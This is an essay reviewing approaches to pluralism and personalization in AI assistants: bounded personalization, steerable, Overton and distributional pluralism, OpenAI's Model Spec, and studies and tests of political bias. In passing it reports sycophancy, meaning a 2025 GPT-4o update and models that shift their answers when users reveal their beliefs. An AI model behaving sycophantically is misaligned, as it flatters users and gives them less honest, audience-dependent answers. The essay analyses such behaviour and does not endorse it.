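Gârbacea proposes constraints of this kind under the name "bounded personalization". Under this proposal, behavior that affects other people must be the same for everyone, whatever a user prefers. This category covers factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties. Behavior that mainly affects the user, such as tone, length, format and technical level, can vary freely. Value-laden topics fall in between. An assistant may personalize answers on these topics only if it does so openly, the user has control, and safeguards keep it from reinforcing biased or harmful patterns. Gârbacea would set the exact limits through public deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values.

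One objection is that personalization destroys shared standards. If every user's assistant behaves differently, regulators and researchers can't easily audit any of them. Gârbacea replies that an assistant can adapt its style and emphasis while keeping its commitment to accuracy fixed. Assistants already behave inconsistently, so careful personalization might even make them more consistent in the respects that matter.

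The reply works for tone and technical level, but "emphasis" is a problem. Gârbacea's discussion lists it among the things that mainly affect the user, yet the paper's summary of what an assistant may freely personalize leaves it out. On a question like the minimum wage, which study comes first can determine what a reader concludes, and a limit that only requires each sentence to be accurate would allow that.

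Gârbacea concedes more to the objection about filter bubbles, in which people hear only what confirms their views. An assistant summarizes and analyzes information as well as selecting it, so it could isolate a user from other views more completely than a social media feed does. If everyone relied on a differently calibrated assistant, common knowledge might erode. But averaging creates the opposite problem by making opinions more alike. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

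The proposed remedy is to satisfy each user's preferences as far as possible while requiring a minimum diversity of viewpoints. Gârbacea adds that many people would prefer not to be in a filter bubble, and that an assistant could learn this preference along with the others. Requiring a minimum would probably make answers less one-sided. It wouldn't ensure that opponents heard the same opposing arguments, so it would help individual users more than it would help deliberation.

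Another objection is that an assistant with a detailed profile of someone is well placed to manipulate them. Gârbacea answers that imposing majority preferences on everyone is manipulation too. That stretches the word, because people can notice and criticize a norm that applies to everybody, but they can't object to an adaptation they don't know about. The paper's practical proposals are more convincing. It argues that users should be able to see what an assistant has inferred about them, correct or delete it, and override it.

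### An experiment with tailored corrections

Personalization might also help people reach the truth. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,265 people in the weeks before and after the 2024 US presidential election. Groups of 10 to 28 took part at the same time, in three rounds. In each round, participants read a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, rated how much they believed it on a five-point scale, and explained why. Two of the three statements were false.

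Participants then saw three other responses and could revise their rating. In the control group all three came from other people. In the treatment group two came from people and one from a bot built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. At the end of each round, participants chose three respondents to follow, which made those respondents more likely to appear again.

The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true. Software used each participant's demographics and personality to predict which news outlets the participant preferred and whether they would respond best to credible sources, empathy or evidence. The bot drew on more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets across the political spectrum and wrote up to four sentences in the voice of an informed citizen. Everyone who rated a given statement therefore got the same verdict, with different sources and rhetoric.

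People who saw the bot moved toward the truth by an average of 0.35 points, compared with 0.10 in the control group. This quarter-point difference appeared for both true and false statements and across demographic groups. About 70 percent of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, although roughly half the group said afterward that they had felt they were dealing with one.

Proma and colleagues also report that the treatment group followed more accurate people. The respondents they followed averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (completely accurate) to 4 (completely wrong), against 2.02 for the control group. To make the comparison fair, the calculation left out the most accurate respondent each participant followed. But for bot followers, this removed the bot and left two people, while for the control group it removed the most accurate of three people. If opinions were spread evenly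 over the scale and everyone chose at random, that difference alone would give bot followers a score of 2.0 and the control group 2.6. The finding about whom people followed is therefore much less secure than the one about what they believed.

Even the result about beliefs doesn't show that personalization helped, because the control group had no bot. A bot that gave everyone the same accurate, sourced message might have done just as well. Within the treatment group, participants moved further toward the truth when the bot cited a politically mixed set of outlets than when all its sources leaned the same way. This suggests that matching sources to the reader isn't the best approach, though the experiment did not randomize the mix of sources. An assistant in ordinary use also has to find the truth for itself, and economists disagree about how California's wage law affected employment. Proma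 and colleagues warn that a similar bot without their safeguards could spread falsehoods.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI came out in favor of customization within months of launching ChatGPT. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) proposed that users should be able to define their AI's values "up to limits defined by society", even if OpenAI strongly disagreed with the resulting answers. The company argued that setting all the limits itself, or building one monolithic system, would concentrate too much power, and said the public should help decide the defaults and limits. It also warned that extreme customization could produce sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs.

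Sycophancy became a problem in a 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt slightly off", but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it responded well.

OpenAI has described the effects of customization in different ways. *The power of personalized AI* (2025) said that one user's ChatGPT might respond very differently from another's, "very much by design". Six months later, *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) said that ChatGPT is objective by default and that its controls change how it communicates facts, but not the facts themselves.

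The detailed rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has revised it since the October 2025 version described here, but the *Model Release Notes* for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to the rules on objectivity or personalization. By default, the model should give the relevant context on a moral question without taking a stance, and should give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This rule and the rule against changing a stance solely to agree with the user are both "user-level", which means that only an explicit instruction can override them. Weaker rules, called guidelines, can give way to contextual cues or the user's history.

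Personalization in ChatGPT may never override anything stronger than a guideline. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided essay on why cities should limit buildings to three stories, and ChatGPT should write it. But it should not take a side just because its memory suggests the user would like that. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use its own system-level instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

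These rules leave a gap because expressing uncertainty is only a guideline. ChatGPT could presumably hedge less with a user whose history suggests they prefer confident answers, even though uncertainty is a large part of an honest answer on the minimum wage. The *Model Spec* also describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it.

### Perspectives requested and perspectives inferred

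OpenAI's distinction between explicit instructions and inferred preferences matters for steerable pluralism in general, because the definition of steerable pluralism leaves open where the attribute *a* comes from. A user can name a perspective, or the assistant can infer one from identity cues and apply it without telling the user. The case for personalization is much stronger when the user names the perspective.

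An assistant can answer from a perspective the user requests and still be consistent across audiences. If a Democrat and a Republican both ask for the strongest case against the $20 wage, both can get the same answer, because *M*(*x*, *a*) depends only on the question and the perspective. But if the assistant infers the perspective instead, *a* depends on the user, and two people who type the same words get different answers.

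Users who request a perspective also know how to interpret the result. They know the assistant would have argued against the wage law whether or not it reduced employment, so they won't treat its conclusion as evidence, though they may learn from its arguments. Someone who gets the same text without asking for it may mistake it for the assistant's own judgment and give it too much weight.

Inference also adds errors. Fewer than half of the Democrats in the Napolitan survey thought that minimum wage rises don't reduce jobs, so an assistant that correctly guessed users were Democrats and assumed they held this belief would be wrong about most of them. The argument from autonomy gives little support to silent inference, since users can't control a choice they don't know the assistant has made.

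The best argument for inferring what people want is that asking for it takes effort. Gârbacea points out that people whose preferences differ from the default have to keep rewording their requests to get what they need, and some may not know what to ask for. Inference can also clarify what a question means. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user asks for the Giants' roster, and the assistant knows from memory that the user follows the San Francisco baseball team, not the New York football team. Inferring a user's politics usually doesn't clarify the question, because "Did the $20 wage cost jobs?" means the same thing whoever asks it.

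"Is the $20 wage good for people like me?" is a harder case. A restaurant owner and a cook who ask this are asking different questions, and the right answers may differ in substance. The assistant can still say that it assumes the user is, for instance, an owner, so that the user can correct it. Fitting an answer to an assumption that the user can see and reject is close to fitting it at the user's request.

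Some requests, however, are no better than silent inferences, because they give the person reading the answer no more reason to discount it. A user may have written a standing instruction a year ago and forgotten it, or the request may come from someone else. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company that builds a product on the model instructs it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model answers "no" and gives an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

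Letting people request a perspective also does little to build common ground if they only request their own, though opponents can at least request each other's and see what the other side sees. But steerable pluralism leaves open what an assistant should tell someone who names no perspective. *M*(*x*, *a*) has no value without an *a*, so the developer still has to choose a default answer.

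## The case for one answer that sets out the range of reasonable views

An assistant can give everyone the same answer without taking a side if the answer sets out every reasonable view. Sorensen and colleagues call this aim Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism has no default for people who ask a question without naming a perspective, and Overton pluralism could provide one.

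The definition distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for instance on grounds of safety. The window for a question *x* is then the set of all reasonable answers,

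*W*(*x*) = {*y* : *y* is a reasonable answer to *x*},

and a model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*). A single text can meet this condition by combining the answers. Nothing in the definition refers to the user, so a model that satisfied it would be consistent across audiences.

If someone asked whether minimum wage rises do more harm than good, such a model might answer:

California's $20 fast-food wage raised pay by roughly 7 to 11 percent, and prices rose too. Economists disagree about its effect on jobs. Clemens and colleagues estimate that employment ended up about 3.5 percent lower than it would have been, while Reich found no loss. Dube showed that the result depends on which places California is compared with. People who accept the same figures still reach different conclusions. Some think a raise for most low-paid workers is worth some lost jobs. Others give priority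 to the people who would lose work. Some would set the wage region by region, because the same minimum costs employers more where pay is low. Others oppose any legal minimum and want workers and employers to agree on their own terms. US voters split 44 to 43 percent on whether a higher minimum wage or more entry-level jobs matters more.

The text states the rise in pay as fact because it is correct. The range of reasonable views consists of the competing estimates and the four positions on what to do. A restaurant owner and a cook would each read the case the other relies on, and either could show the text to the other.

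The drawback of such an answer is that it gives no verdict. On questions of value this loses no evidence, since there was no correct verdict to report. But on a factual question where the assistant has good grounds for a conclusion, a list of views leaves out that useful conclusion. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the format mainly for advice, where models often give confident but inconsistent opinions that sway people's judgment.

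### Training a model to cover more views

Ordinary training already pushes models somewhat towards answers that set out more than one view. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They asked each version 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, five times each, and had GPT-4 label every answer as yes, no, both or other. The raw model mostly answered yes or no, and its position varied more from one sample to the next. The assistant gave both sides far more often, and its answers averaged 412 words instead of 37. Most of the content it left out was unhelpful. Views that had been spread across many answers now appeared together in one, although an answer needed only two sides to count as "both".

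For Lake and colleagues this was a side effect of training. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models for it deliberately. They start with 218,000 perspectives on 31,000 everyday situations. Each perspective names a value, right or duty that bears on the situation, and ChatGPT wrote them for people to review. Many repeat one another, so software filters out near-duplicates and language models vote on whether suspected duplicates are the same. A language model then adds perspectives until every situation has at least five. These steps raise the share of entries without redundancy from 48 to 91 percent.

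The next step is to train a separate model to detect whether two sentences express the same perspective. To prevent several sentences in an answer from matching the same reference perspective, the procedure pairs a sentence with a reference only if each is the other's best match and they are similar enough. It then sets that pair aside and repeats with the rest.

The model first learns a fixed layout, with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. It then writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer can get up to 1.5 points for coverage (the share of reference perspectives it matches), up to 0.3 for uniqueness (the share of its own perspectives that are distinct) and up to 0.2 for following the layout. Training makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely.

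Training raised the score of the model Qwen3-8B from 21.0 to 47.2 out of 100 on the paper's own test, which measures how strongly an answer implies the reference perspectives. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2, even with an explicit instruction to give several perspectives. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, a benchmark based on the views of ordinary people, the trained model scored 0.428, below GPT-5.4's 0.441 but above the 0.337 of the untrained model with the explicit instruction. The training evidently helps, but some of the trained model's advantage on the paper's own test probably comes from practice on similar material.

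When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, a smaller model kept lengthening its answers to increase coverage. When they weighted the reward equally with coverage, the score on prompts with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

However, the reward does not measure whether a perspective should be included. An answer that matches every reference can add a view nobody holds without lowering its reward, as long as that view is distinct.

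### Measuring coverage

A measure of Overton pluralism therefore has to count the unsupported views an answer adds as well as the supported views it omits. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) pairs coverage, the share of supported views that an answer includes, with validity, the share of views in the answer that people support. Suppose the minimum wage question has four supported positions. An answer with all four plus two that nobody holds has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.67. An answer with only two of the four has a coverage of 0.5 and a validity of 1.

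Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built OvertonBench to measure coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 US participants, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and chose 60 questions about politics and values. Each participant took three questions. For each one they wrote down their own view, rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well the answer represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software used the votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions. An answer covers a group's view if the group rates it 4 or higher on average:

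coverage = (number of views in *W*(*x*) that the answer covers) / (number of views in *W*(*x*)).

A question about gun control produced six views. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and a mixed position (5 percent) would cover two of the six and score 0.33. Weighting each view by its share of participants would raise the score to 0.66.

The eight models, which newer ones have since replaced, had average coverage scores between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that covered one view per question would have scored 0.169, which implies about six views per question. The models therefore typically covered a little over two. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight answers covered it raised the score to only 0.687. On the weighted measure, every model except DeepSeek V3 did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group.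 Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, since people who hold the same view can disagree about whether an answer represents it.

The scores for small groups are also uncertain. About 60 people answered each question, so roughly three of them held the mixed position on guns.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) instead takes views from about 1,200 Reddit threads. It breaks the comments into single claims and checks how many of them an answer includes. This gives a larger supply of opinions, but Reddit's users are not typical of any country, and the researchers agreed to present their results as specific to the platform.

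Models seem to cover topics more easily than views. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 wrote book reviews in the voices of different personas and covered 98 percent of the topics that human reviewers raised. All the models tested covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives. An answer on the minimum wage could mention jobs, prices and poverty without explaining what anyone thinks about them. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests how well models distinguish views by asking them to count and match distinct opinions on controversial topics.

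### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six AI assistants and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent. Claude gave both sides in the other 57 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent and only left-leaning arguments in 7 percent. Grok and Arya, which their makers promote as alternatives to liberal AI, also gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones.

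The Post had told the assistants to use no more than 30 words and write at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without some of these conditions. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
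| Repeat without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Repeat without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Repeat without the instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

For the last row, the author kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favor the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favor the right-leaning one. An instruction not to give "the essay" a title may also have affected the assistants' answers. The author suspects, on weak evidence, that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side.

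Few people ask for political answers in 30 words, so the Post's percentages are a poor guide to what users normally see. But the word limit can't explain the gap between assistants, because Gemini included both sides within the same limit.

### False balance

Gemini's high score also shows how a test like this can reward the wrong thing. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only assistant to offer an argument in favor, that conquest could strengthen the US economy. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that asking for balance on them treats facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

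Sorensen and colleagues recognize that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, but part of the problem is their definition, under which an answer can count as reasonable just because it is popular. Many people doubt that human activity is warming the climate, so on a literal reading of the definition that view belongs in the window, even though the evidence against it is conclusive.

The obvious way to avoid false balance is to set out a range of views only when no correct answer exists, which is how Sorensen and colleagues introduce the idea. An assistant would then tell everyone that human activity is warming the climate and set out the range of views on what to do about it. It would have to divide other mixed questions in the same way, as the minimum wage answer does when it states that pay rose before turning to the dispute over jobs. OvertonBench largely avoids the problem by using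 questions that facts alone can't resolve, so a high score on it is no evidence that a model can avoid false balance.

The repair doesn't help when the evidence is strong but not conclusive. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has in such cases. Support among researchers should be stated separately from support among the public, because the two groups can favor opposing answers. If the evidence favored one estimate of job losses and most voters believed another, a single label such as "widely held" would mislead.

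Models may not be good at judging how common each view is. Mundada and colleagues asked models to rank opinions by expected Reddit upvotes, and the models did poorly. An assistant with search could cite a poll instead, where one exists.

### Who draws the window

Someone has to decide how many supporters make a view reasonable. In the gun control example, a minimum of 5 percent might keep all six views. A minimum of 10 percent would remove the mixed position and at least one of the four other minority views, which together have only 34 percent of participants. The LessWrong author's rule about fringe questions also limits the range of reasonable views, and it cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers by more than half. How biased the model appears therefore depends heavily on which disagreements the tester considers reasonable.

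Developers also draw a window when they train models to argue for some positions and not others. *POW* (2025) mapped the political positions that a range of models would argue for. Most would not or could not argue for left-wing or right-wing authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine free-market economics with social liberalism. Yet most would defend positions further left and more liberal than their own default. Opposition to any legal minimum wage is a typical free-market position, so a model with these limits could hardly represent it well. The windows of Meta's Llama models grew steadily from version 2 to version 4, to cover up to half of the political space. This growth probably reflects changes in how Meta built the models more than changes in what the public considered reasonable.

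In Fu and colleagues' method, ChatGPT largely determines which views count, because the reward measures success against perspectives it wrote. People reviewed these perspectives, but reviewers can more easily reject a bad one than notice a missing one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may favor the values of majority groups.

Defenders of Overton pluralism can reply that every answer leaves out some views, and that a single verdict leaves out all but one. A list at least makes omissions easier to see. If everyone gets the same list, a group can show with one screenshot that the assistant omits its view for everybody, whereas a group that gets a tailored answer may never learn what others were told. This is a good reason to prefer a list to an unexplained verdict, but it doesn't settle which views the list should include. A developer would still need a way to decide that people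 on different sides could accept, such as polls with a published minimum level of support.

### Order and emphasis

*W*(*x*) is an unordered set, but a text has to put something first. The minimum wage answer above gives the estimate of job losses before the finding of no loss. Reversing them, or spending five sentences on one position and only one on another, would leave the set unchanged, so the definition has the same gap as Gârbacea's bounded personalization.

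The LessWrong replication suggests that answers with arguments from both sides often still favor one of them. After the author removed fringe questions, GPT-5.5 gave arguments from both sides in 81 percent of its answers. Two newer language models then scored the same answers for subtler preferences and found at least some leftward preference in 73 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 always gave both sides, and the scorers found at least some leftward preference in 30 percent of its answers. Some of this comes from loaded questions. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or "academic freedom" should prevail, so a defense of academic freedom counted as left-leaning. When the scorers judged each answer's overall leaning, they still placed 67 percent of GPT-5.5's answers left of center, most of them only moderately, compared with 16 percent of Claude's.

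Coverage and neutrality may conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Models with higher coverage tended to be seen as leaning more Democratic (the correlation was −0.41, with lower slant scores meaning a stronger Democratic slant). An answer can appear neutral by staying vague and leaving out minority views. But the comparison included only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

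A developer could reduce the problem by ordering the views according to a public rule, such as putting the best-supported estimate first, or by randomizing the order. Random order would give two people different texts, but it wouldn't favor either group. OvertonBench also provides some protection because it asks the holders of each view whether an answer represents them, and they are unlikely to give a 4 out of 5 to an answer that mentions their view only briefly and grudgingly. Checking only whether each view is present would miss an assistant that always put the asker's side first.

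### Windows that move

Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer of the crowd's views when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. This sycophancy violates audience consistency, because the answer depends on the user as well as the question. Instructing an assistant to present several views is therefore not enough to guarantee consistency.

Differences between countries are harder to handle because the range of reasonable views may change from one country to another. The Washington Post counted GPT-5.5's support for single-payer health care, in which one public insurer covers everyone, as left-leaning. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* points out that publicly funded health care is popular even among conservatives in most other English-speaking countries. Wu and Bodhwani propose letting the set of views depend on a reference group *g*, such as a country.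 But an assistant that chose *g* by guessing where the asker lives would be tailoring its answers.

An AI can avoid this by treating the country as part of the question. A Canadian and an American who ask about US health care should both get the range of views in the United States. If the question names no country, the AI can state which country's debate it is describing, and the user can ask about another. This works less well for a general moral question, such as whether abortion is wrong. Covering every country's views would make the answer very long and present as reasonable some positions that many readers consider indefensible.

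Little evidence exists so far on how well an answer designed for one country would represent people in another. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to mid-October 2026 and found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four treated the population as a whole, without comparing countries or subgroups.

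## The case for matching the spread of opinion in a population

An answer that sets out the range of reasonable views can give a position held by 5 percent of people as much room as one held by 61 percent. Sorensen and colleagues define another kind of pluralism by frequency. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. If 70 percent of people hold an opinion, as Ziems and colleagues put it, the model should express it 70 percent of the time. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

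*P*<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*),

where *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *g* the population. The left side is the model's probability of giving that answer, and the right side is the share of people who give it. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether a model meets this condition, because it concerns how often each answer appears over many samples.

### Representation in proportion

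The main argument for matching is that ordinary training can make a model always give the answer that only a narrow majority prefers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers with almost equal support. A model trained only to maximize the learned reward will always give the slightly more popular one, and will switch completely if a few raters change sides. A model that matched the raters would go from giving the first answer, say, 51 percent of the time to giving it 49 percent of the time.

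Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their members' preferences, call exact matching "random dictatorship" because it amounts to picking one person at random and adopting their first choice. This method never picks an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer, and winning more support never reduces an answer's chances. A faction also can't gain by exaggerating, because its favorite answer can't come up more often than its share of the population, whatever rankings its members report.

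Developers can't achieve exact matching with the data they usually collect, because it records only which of two answers a rater prefers. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is the first choice of half the raters in the second population and of nobody in the first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations could have produced the data and aim for a weaker kind of proportionality. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a set of models instead of one. For any two answers, the share of the set's reward functions that favor the first should equal the share of raters who do. Each model then has a coherent outlook, unlike a single model that drew every answer separately.

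Matching has a more practical use in simulating a population. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) points out that fewer people now respond to polls and polling has become more expensive. A model that reproduced public opinion could help a local government that can't afford a poll, or let researchers test draft questions before a survey. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a California voter who wants to know how the state might vote on a ballot measure. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be useless for all of this. But someone who asks whether the $20 wage eliminated jobs usually wants to know about its effect on employment, not about public opinion.

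### Measuring the fit

The usual test compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of the people surveyed. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the probabilities each model gave to the options were from the percentages of the public who chose them.

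This distance is the least work needed to turn one set of percentages into the other, where moving 1 percent of the answers by one option costs 0.01. It suits survey questions because their options usually have an order. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that ignores order would treat them as equally wrong. For ordered options, the distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals:

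*W* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*F*<sub>public</sub>(*k*) − *F*<sub>model</sub>(*k*)|,

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at option *k* or below. With *N* options, the largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so Santurkar and colleagues report 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), averaged over questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

One Pew question, which Jo reproduces, asks what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. About 54 percent of respondents said it should be a top priority, 34 percent important but not top, 8 percent a lower priority, and 4 percent said it should not be done. The running totals are 54, 88, 96 and 100 percent. For a model that always answers "top priority", they are all 100 percent. The gaps between the two sets of totals are 0.46, 0.12, 0.04 and 0, which add up to a *W* of 0.62, so the score is 1 − 0.62/3, or 0.79.

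| Source of answers | Top | Important | Lower | Not done | *W* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 54% | 34% | 8% | 4% | 0 | 1 |
| Model that always gives the top answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Model that picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.71 |

A score of 0.79 therefore doesn't show that a model reproduces any of the public's disagreement. Some audits also use the same distance to compare the answers an assistant gives to two groups of askers.

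### How well models match

None of the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested matched the opinions of the US public well. Each of 60 demographic groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback tended to do worse than its untuned ones, and one of the feedback-trained models typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer.

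Models have described opinion better than they have reproduced it. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) demonstrates this with a biased coin. The prompt told a model how often the coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model could state the right percentage, but its probability of answering "heads" was far from it.

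Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) also found this gap in *Speak vs. Know*, which asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. The models' stated percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88, while their answer probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80. On 37 percent of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one the model was most likely to choose.

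Even the higher scores can mislead. When one of these models, OLMo, estimated opinion without being told a country, its percentages matched Mongolia better than almost anywhere else, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so any model that spreads its guesses widely will match them well, even if it has learned nothing about Mongolian opinion.

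Researchers also simulate people one at a time, by giving a model a survey respondent's profile and asking it to answer in character. Gong and colleagues compared this with asking the model directly for the percentages, on 84 policy questions for each of 20 US demographic groups. Asking for the percentages was more accurate in 77 percent of cases. The simulated individuals were too much alike, at least with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 2,012 Singaporean respondents. The model reproduced average opinions moderately well, but its simulated public also disagreed too little, and combined opinions in ways that bore little resemblance to the real public's.

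Not every study finds such a large loss of variety. In the Mandarin-language test in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept about 85 percent of the variance in people's answers, more than a conventional statistical method did. The paper still describes them as too inaccurate to replace a survey, though useful for piloting one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, reach a similar conclusion after comparing 37 models with a workplace survey in Lithuania. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data, about the same as a simple statistical method without a language model (0.82).

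Jo trained a small Llama model on part of the Pew data, which reduced the average distance between its answers and public opinion from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions left out of the training data. Training the model instead to match people's answers from the game show *Family Feud* made it worse at creative work. Jo concludes that the side effects of such training are hard to predict.

### Two neighbors, opposite verdicts

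Suppose an assistant matches public opinion perfectly. If 60 percent of the public answers yes to a contested question and 40 percent answers no, the assistant will answer yes 60 percent of the time. When two neighbors ask it the question, the probability that the first gets a yes and the second gets a no is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The reverse is equally likely, so they get opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

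The assistant gives each verdict with the same probability to every user, so it meets Timoneda's condition and passes a test for tailoring, but it gives conflicting answers to almost half of all pairs of neighbors. If ten people asked, they would all get the same verdict less than 1 percent of the time. More options make conflict more likely, and on the education question two people would get different answers nearly 60 percent of the time.

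Such an assistant can't settle an argument, since either side can keep asking until it hears the answer it wants. Its verdict is worth about as much as the opinion of one person picked at random. That is especially unhelpful when the question is factual. An assistant that matched the voters in the Napolitan survey would more often say that minimum wage rises reduce jobs than that they don't, and it would keep doing so until the voters changed their minds, whatever economists discovered. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a matching model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and suggest first limiting it to reasonable answers. That would remove some bad answers, but two people asking the same question could still get opposite answers.

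The conflict disappears if the assistant always gives its most probable answer, but then everyone hears yes and the 40 percent are no longer represented. Alternatively, the developer could draw one answer at random and give it to everybody, which is closer to how random dictatorship works for a group that has to make one decision together. This would make the assistant consistent, but there would be a 40 percent chance that the whole public hears only the minority's view. People who want to understand a question have little reason to accept such a lottery as fair, though a group that has to act may do so.

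An assistant can match the spread of opinion in a population while tailoring its answers to each person, just as it can be neutral on average while doing so. If 60 percent of the public would answer yes to a question and 40 percent would answer no, an assistant that told each person what they already believed would give answers that, taken together, matched public opinion exactly.

### Whose opinions to match

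A developer also has to choose which population to match. On California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, it could be Californians, all Americans or the workers themselves, and the percentages for and against would probably differ in each group. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which have no obvious target population, and add that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

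Using the whole world as the population still requires choosing whether to weight people or countries equally. Suppose 20 percent of people say yes in a country of 90 million, and 80 percent in a country of 10 million. Counting every person equally gives 26 percent yes, while counting every country equally gives 50 percent. Wu and Bodhwani warn that equal weighting of parts also depends on how someone defines them, since splitting one in two can increase its influence without any change in opinion.

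A model can match a country's overall split of opinion and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a country consists of two groups of equal size, and option A is preferred by 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still reproduces the national split of 50 to 50 exactly. Something similar can happen between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) tested three ways of prompting four models. The method that most often scored best on conventional measures also did most to flatten the differences between countries.

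Errors may also concentrate on particular subjects and groups. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Prompting in local languages only partly helped.

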